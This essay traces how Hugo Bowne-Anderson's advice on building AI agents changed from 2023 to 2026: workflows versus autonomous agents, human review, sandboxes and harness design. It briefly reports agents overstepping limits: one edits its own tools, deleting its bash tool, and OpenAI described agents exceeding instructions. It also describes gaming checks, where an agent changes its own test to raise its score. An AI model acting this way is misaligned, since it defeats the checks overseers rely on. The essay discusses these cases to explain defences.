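Companies can also combine the two designs, as in the agent whose refund tool enforced the 30-day rule. Microsoft's developer documentation describes how to wrap a workflow as a tool that agents can call. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* compares this kind of system to an assembly line, where skilled workers make decisions at each station but someone has already planned the overall flow.

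### Who checks the work?

Structured automation still needs people, because the code sends them the cases it can't settle. That works when the system detects that it can't settle a case. An agent that gives a wrong answer with high confidence won't flag the case for review, so someone also has to check a sample of the cases it marks as closed.

Checking becomes harder as agents get faster. In March 2026 Willison (2026) endorsed another programmer's warning that people who leave coding agents running unattended don't notice small errors piling up until the code is a mess. Willison added that changes developers would once have considered over weeks now arrive in hours. The other programmer advised slowing down and limiting how much code the agents produce. That gives up some of the speed that made agents attractive, just as reading every draft used up the time Dettmers hoped to save on email.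 A business can lose less time by reviewing only the actions that would do the most damage, as the shop does when it sends refunds over $100 to a manager.

Bowne-Anderson argues for human review mainly because agents can fail at their tasks. But in October 2026, OpenAI described capable agents that had exceeded their instructions, which is a reason to supervise even agents that do their work well.

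## How did his position change between 2023 and 2026?

Bowne-Anderson's early public doubts about LLMs, in March 2024, were about training data rather than supervising agents. In *ChatGPT, Author of The Quixote* (2024), he compared LLMs to a character in a Borges story who sets out to write parts of *Don Quixote* word for word without copying them. LLMs don't store their training texts as such, but the right prompt can make them reproduce long passages. He had got ChatGPT to reproduce large chunks of out-of-copyright novels, including *Pride and Prejudice*.

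He thought training an LLM probably didn't infringe copyright, though he admitted he didn't know enough about the law. But he argued that a legal practice can still be illegitimate. His example was MegaFace, a database of nearly 700,000 people's faces that companies used to train facial recognition systems. It included the faces of children whose mother had posted family photos on Flickr years earlier and more or less forgotten about them. He also feared a society that gave people little incentive to write, paint or make music.

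He hoped generative AI could create something particularly novel, but thought that was "yet to be demonstrated". That doubt is now out of date, since by November 2026 an Anthropic model had solved two open problems in black hole physics.

The essay doesn't mention agents. On the podcast's older website, Bowne-Anderson's page *Episodes Tagged with "Agents"* (2025) lists only three episodes, all from August to October 2025, but this is weak evidence about earlier years because the tagging is patchy. His view of agents in 2023, if he had one, is unclear.

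He published his warnings in 2025, from *Beyond Prompt-and-Pray* around the start of the year to *Stop Building AI Agents* in the summer. The tagged episodes are similarly cautious. In one, the data scientist Randy Olson recommended automating meeting summaries before trying to build a fully autonomous agent. Then, on 22 November, Bowne-Anderson (2025) released an episode with Ravin Kumar of Google DeepMind titled *Why Gemini 3 Will Change How You Build AI Agents*.

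### An agent in 131 lines

Early in 2026 he published the agent tutorial, which O'Reilly later reprinted as *How to Build a General-Purpose AI Agent in 131 Lines of Python*. The agent has four tools. Three read, write and edit files, and the fourth, bash, runs shell commands, the kind a user types into a terminal.

The code has two loops, one inside the other. Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a program that crashes. In the inner loop, the LLM reads the file, edits it, runs it with bash, gets an error and edits the file again. When the LLM has finished, the outer loop waits for the user's next message, then starts the inner loop again. The outer loop keeps the earlier messages, so the user can write "now do the same to the other file".

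Every call sends the LLM the whole conversation so far, and Bowne-Anderson points out that this will grow quickly. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the fiftieth call sends 50,000, and all 50 calls together send about 1.3 million. Larger agents therefore need some way to shorten or summarise their history.

He calls this coding agent general-purpose because it can use bash. With a shell, an LLM can do anything a person could do from a terminal, and it can write a new program when no existing command is suitable. In his demonstration the agent tidies a messy desktop. He also suggests using it to rename holiday photos or find every PDF from last year that contains the word "tax".

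He acknowledges that the 131-line agent has no safety guardrails, token limit, way to save a session or system prompt (the standing instructions that most LLM products have). Nothing in the code would stop an endless loop like the one that cost a company almost $50,000. For readers who want to go further, he recommends studying two other agents, Pi and OpenClaw. Pi is small and can save its sessions. OpenClaw runs all the time, checks things on a schedule and can message its owner without being asked, which is far more freedom than he recommended in 2025.

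The tutorial is still a lesson in how agents work, and he doesn't advise everyone to use an agent. Its second half builds a search agent, because a business that wants one wouldn't start with a coding agent. He mentions that a programmer can make Gemini search the web every time, which is "100% dependable", but he lets the LLM choose whether to search because that pattern works with any supplier's model.

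### Agents that write their own tools

Bowne-Anderson's next project gave the agent more power. *Building Agents That Build Themselves* is his write-up of a workshop he ran with Ivan Leo, an engineer who had worked at Manus. Most of the remarks it quotes have no named speaker, so it is better evidence of what the pair taught than of what either of them thinks.

Each tool in the workshop's agent is a short piece of code in a shared file. If a user wants something the agent can't do, the LLM reads the file, copies the pattern and adds a new tool. Before each step, the program reloads the file if it has changed, so the LLM can use the new tool straight away. In the workshop, the agent wrote and used a tool for creating notes, and also deleted its own bash tool.

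This weakens the safeguard in the refund example, where the refund tool itself enforced the 30-day limit, because an agent that can edit its tools can edit the limit too. The rule is safe only if it is enforced somewhere the agent can't write to, such as the payment system.

The workshop added some of the protections missing from the 131 lines. The agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can't damage the host computer. The program also limited how many actions the agent could take after each user message. Once the agent passed that limit, the program stopped offering the LLM any tools and told it to finish. He and Nichol had wanted ordinary code to overrule an LLM in this way in 2025.

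### "Forget Agents!"

On 5 March 2026, within weeks of these tutorials, Bowne-Anderson and Turnbull taught *Forget Agents! Let's build a workflow instead*. They promised to explain why fully autonomous agents often fail in production, citing drift, hidden errors and blind spots in evaluation, and to provide a framework for deciding how much autonomy and supervision a system needs.

Two weeks earlier, the same two people had scheduled a free lesson on building a search application with an agent. According to the entry for that lesson on Bowne-Anderson's reading list about harnesses, an agent using a plain keyword search tool beat the baseline by 15 to 30% on a standard measure of ranking quality, in tests on shopping searches from Wayfair and Amazon. The two lessons don't really contradict each other, because search suits agents well. An LLM can look at poor results and search again, and a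 bad search does little harm. The "Forget Agents!" lesson is also less extreme than its title, since its description ends by offering "broader ways of doing agentic work".

Episode 71 of Vanishing Gradients, from 18 February, had already described one way to combine the two designs. According to Bowne-Anderson's notes, Samuel Colvin recommended splitting an agent into deterministic workflow code and "stochastic activities", such as calls to an LLM or a database. An engine such as Temporal saves the result of each activity. If the server crashes after the engine has saved the result of the cracked kettle refund, the engine reruns the workflow code from the beginning but uses the saved results instead of repeating the calls. The job then continues from where it stopped, and the customer gets only one refund. If the server crashes after the payment but before the engine saves the result, the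 payment system needs its own check for duplicates.

The code has to be deterministic because it must follow the same path when it receives the same results. Colvin's "workflow" differs slightly from Anthropic's because the LLM can still choose which tool to use next, and the engine just records the choice. The method protects an agent from crashes but doesn't improve its choices. If the LLM refunded the wrong kettle, the engine would save that result too. Colvin also advised building production systems from small, specialised agents that each do one part of the job, which does limit what an LLM can get wrong.

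### From agent skills to refunds

In June, Bowne-Anderson told newsletter readers in *Forget Agent Skills* to forget most of the fashionable ideas about agents, including OpenClaw, which he had recommended studying a few months before. (Skills are reusable instructions that an agent loads when it needs them.) He and Thomas Wiecki of PyMC Labs had hosted about ten hours of conversations with 16 builders about their daily work. The builders kept returning to verification, memory and review, and said much less about swarms of agents or autonomous loops. Bowne-Anderson and Wiecki picked builders they trusted, so these conversations reflect what their circle thinks.

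The same newsletter announced a course on production agents. Turnbull and Bowne-Anderson wrote in *Build Production-Ready AI Agents for the Enterprise* that the course's first workshop would begin by covering when to use LLM calls, workflows or agents.

In July, *What do you build when the models keep changing?* (Bowne-Anderson, 2026) gave builders three questions to answer before adding anything to a harness: what the agent must do, what it must remember, and what happens if it is wrong. An agent that issues a refund in a single turn has almost nothing to remember, but it may still need strict permissions and a person's approval. The customer service agent in Bowne-Anderson's workshop that month prepared refunds and left the approval to a human. In one exercise, a request for bulk customer data got through, and students had to use the agent's log to find the fault and then fix it.

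He was also sceptical about leaving agents to improve their own work for hours. In *Loop Engineering, Without the BS*, Bowne-Anderson (2026) reduced the method to "generate, score, revise, repeat". An agent with access to its own test can raise its score by changing the test. He recommended tests the agent never sees, separate access rights and labels written by people. In his September lesson, *Five Mistakes Everyone Makes When Building AI Agents*, he still treated the choice between a model call, a fixed workflow and an agent loop as the builder's first decision.

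### Do better models make the harness obsolete?

Several of his guests have said that harnesses should shrink as models improve. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka argued in spring 2026 that developers now train models on records of agents at work, so an old harness can hinder a new model. The notes to episode 70, with Strick van Linschoten, describe a shift from systems that were 70% scaffolding and 30% model to ones that are 10% scaffolding and 90% model. These percentages seem to be figurative, since the notes don't explain how anyone would measure them.

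Nicolay Gerold, who builds the coding agent Amp, gave an example. Amp's summaries of long conversations kept losing important details, so his team built a feature for handing work over to a new conversation. When the summaries improved, the team deleted the feature.

In *Stop Overengineering Your Agent Harness*, Bowne-Anderson calls this absorption the "Kirby effect", presumably after the video game character who swallows enemies and gains their powers. He also argues that coding agents and personal assistants dominate the discussion even though most agents are simpler. He compares asking which techniques an agent needs to asking how many testicles the average human has, because the answer may be defensible but describes almost nobody.

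That argument also applies to the claim that harnesses are shrinking. In his July newsletter, Bowne-Anderson wrote that "Claude Code's harness is evidence about Claude Code." By the same reasoning, Amp's removal of a feature is evidence only about Amp. Programmers watch these tools work and can test the results, so they can quickly see whether removing a part breaks anything, while a company whose agent answers customers may not find out for weeks.

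The newsletter's one example from outside programming is an assistant built by Maven Clinic, a healthcare company unrelated to the course platform. Fixed safety checks run first, then a lead agent passes requests to four specialist agents. The company initially offered the assistant to 20% of users and didn't let it answer questions about insurance benefits, where a mistake could cost someone tens of thousands of dollars. Four months later, it was available to all users and answered benefits questions too. William Horton, who built it, was due to explain on the show which parts of the harness newer models had allowed the team to remove. But each new ability had to pass its own release test, which was stricter where a mistake would be more serious. Better models may make these tests easier to pass, but there is still a reason to run them.

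The shrinking harness weakens part of Bowne-Anderson's 2025 advice. Two of the five patterns in *Stop Building AI Agents*, prompt chaining and orchestrator-worker, partly make up for models that plan badly. A team that built an elaborate version of either in 2025 may now be maintaining code that makes its product worse. His advice about permissions, approvals and testing holds up much better because it is meant to limit and detect mistakes, which all models make.

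Review may even take up a larger share of the work. One reader of the July newsletter replied that his agents now work day and night, and that the limit on their output is how fast he can approve it. He keeps adding features that cut the time he needs to review a change from 20 minutes to two.

### Why did he change?

His expectations of models changed most clearly. *Beyond Prompt-and-Pray* warned of diminishing returns for companies betting on ever more powerful LLMs. Nichol may have written that passage, but Bowne-Anderson put his name to it. By July 2026, he was advising people not to build features that the next model might make unnecessary, which makes sense only if models keep improving.

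Better models probably changed his mind about how much software to build around an LLM, but there is less evidence that they changed his mind about autonomy. He taught "Forget Agents!" more than three months after the Gemini 3 episode, and his July agent still couldn't pay a refund by itself.

Another possibility is that his opinion stayed the same and he may have turned to a different kind of agent. *Beyond Prompt-and-Pray* was about systems that deal with a company's customers, while the agents he built in early 2026 tidied a desktop and answered their owner on the messaging app Telegram. *Stop Building AI Agents* had already allowed agents under a person's supervision. This explains the spring tutorials well, but by summer he had returned to agents that deal with customers. His July workshop was about a customer service agent, and the enterprise course promised students one for an online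 shop.

He may also have followed his audience. "We asked 1,000 builders what they needed to learn next," Bowne-Anderson wrote in June, and the answer "again and again" was production-ready agents for the enterprise. He was introducing an advertisement for his course on that subject, and he doesn't say who the builders were, how he worded the question or how many gave that answer. Still, this is his own explanation for launching the course, and the timing fits. His previous course had finished that spring, and OpenClaw had recently become popular when he and Leo named their workshop after it.

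Demand best explains why he teaches agents at all, but it explains less of what he teaches about them. People who pay for a course on agents may not want to hear when to avoid using them, yet he kept that lesson in both summer courses. His titles also exaggerate the change. "Stop Building AI Agents" and "Forget Agents!" both introduced advice on when agents are useful, and in June he advertised a session on building agents as "Coding Agents Are Dead. Here's How to Build One."
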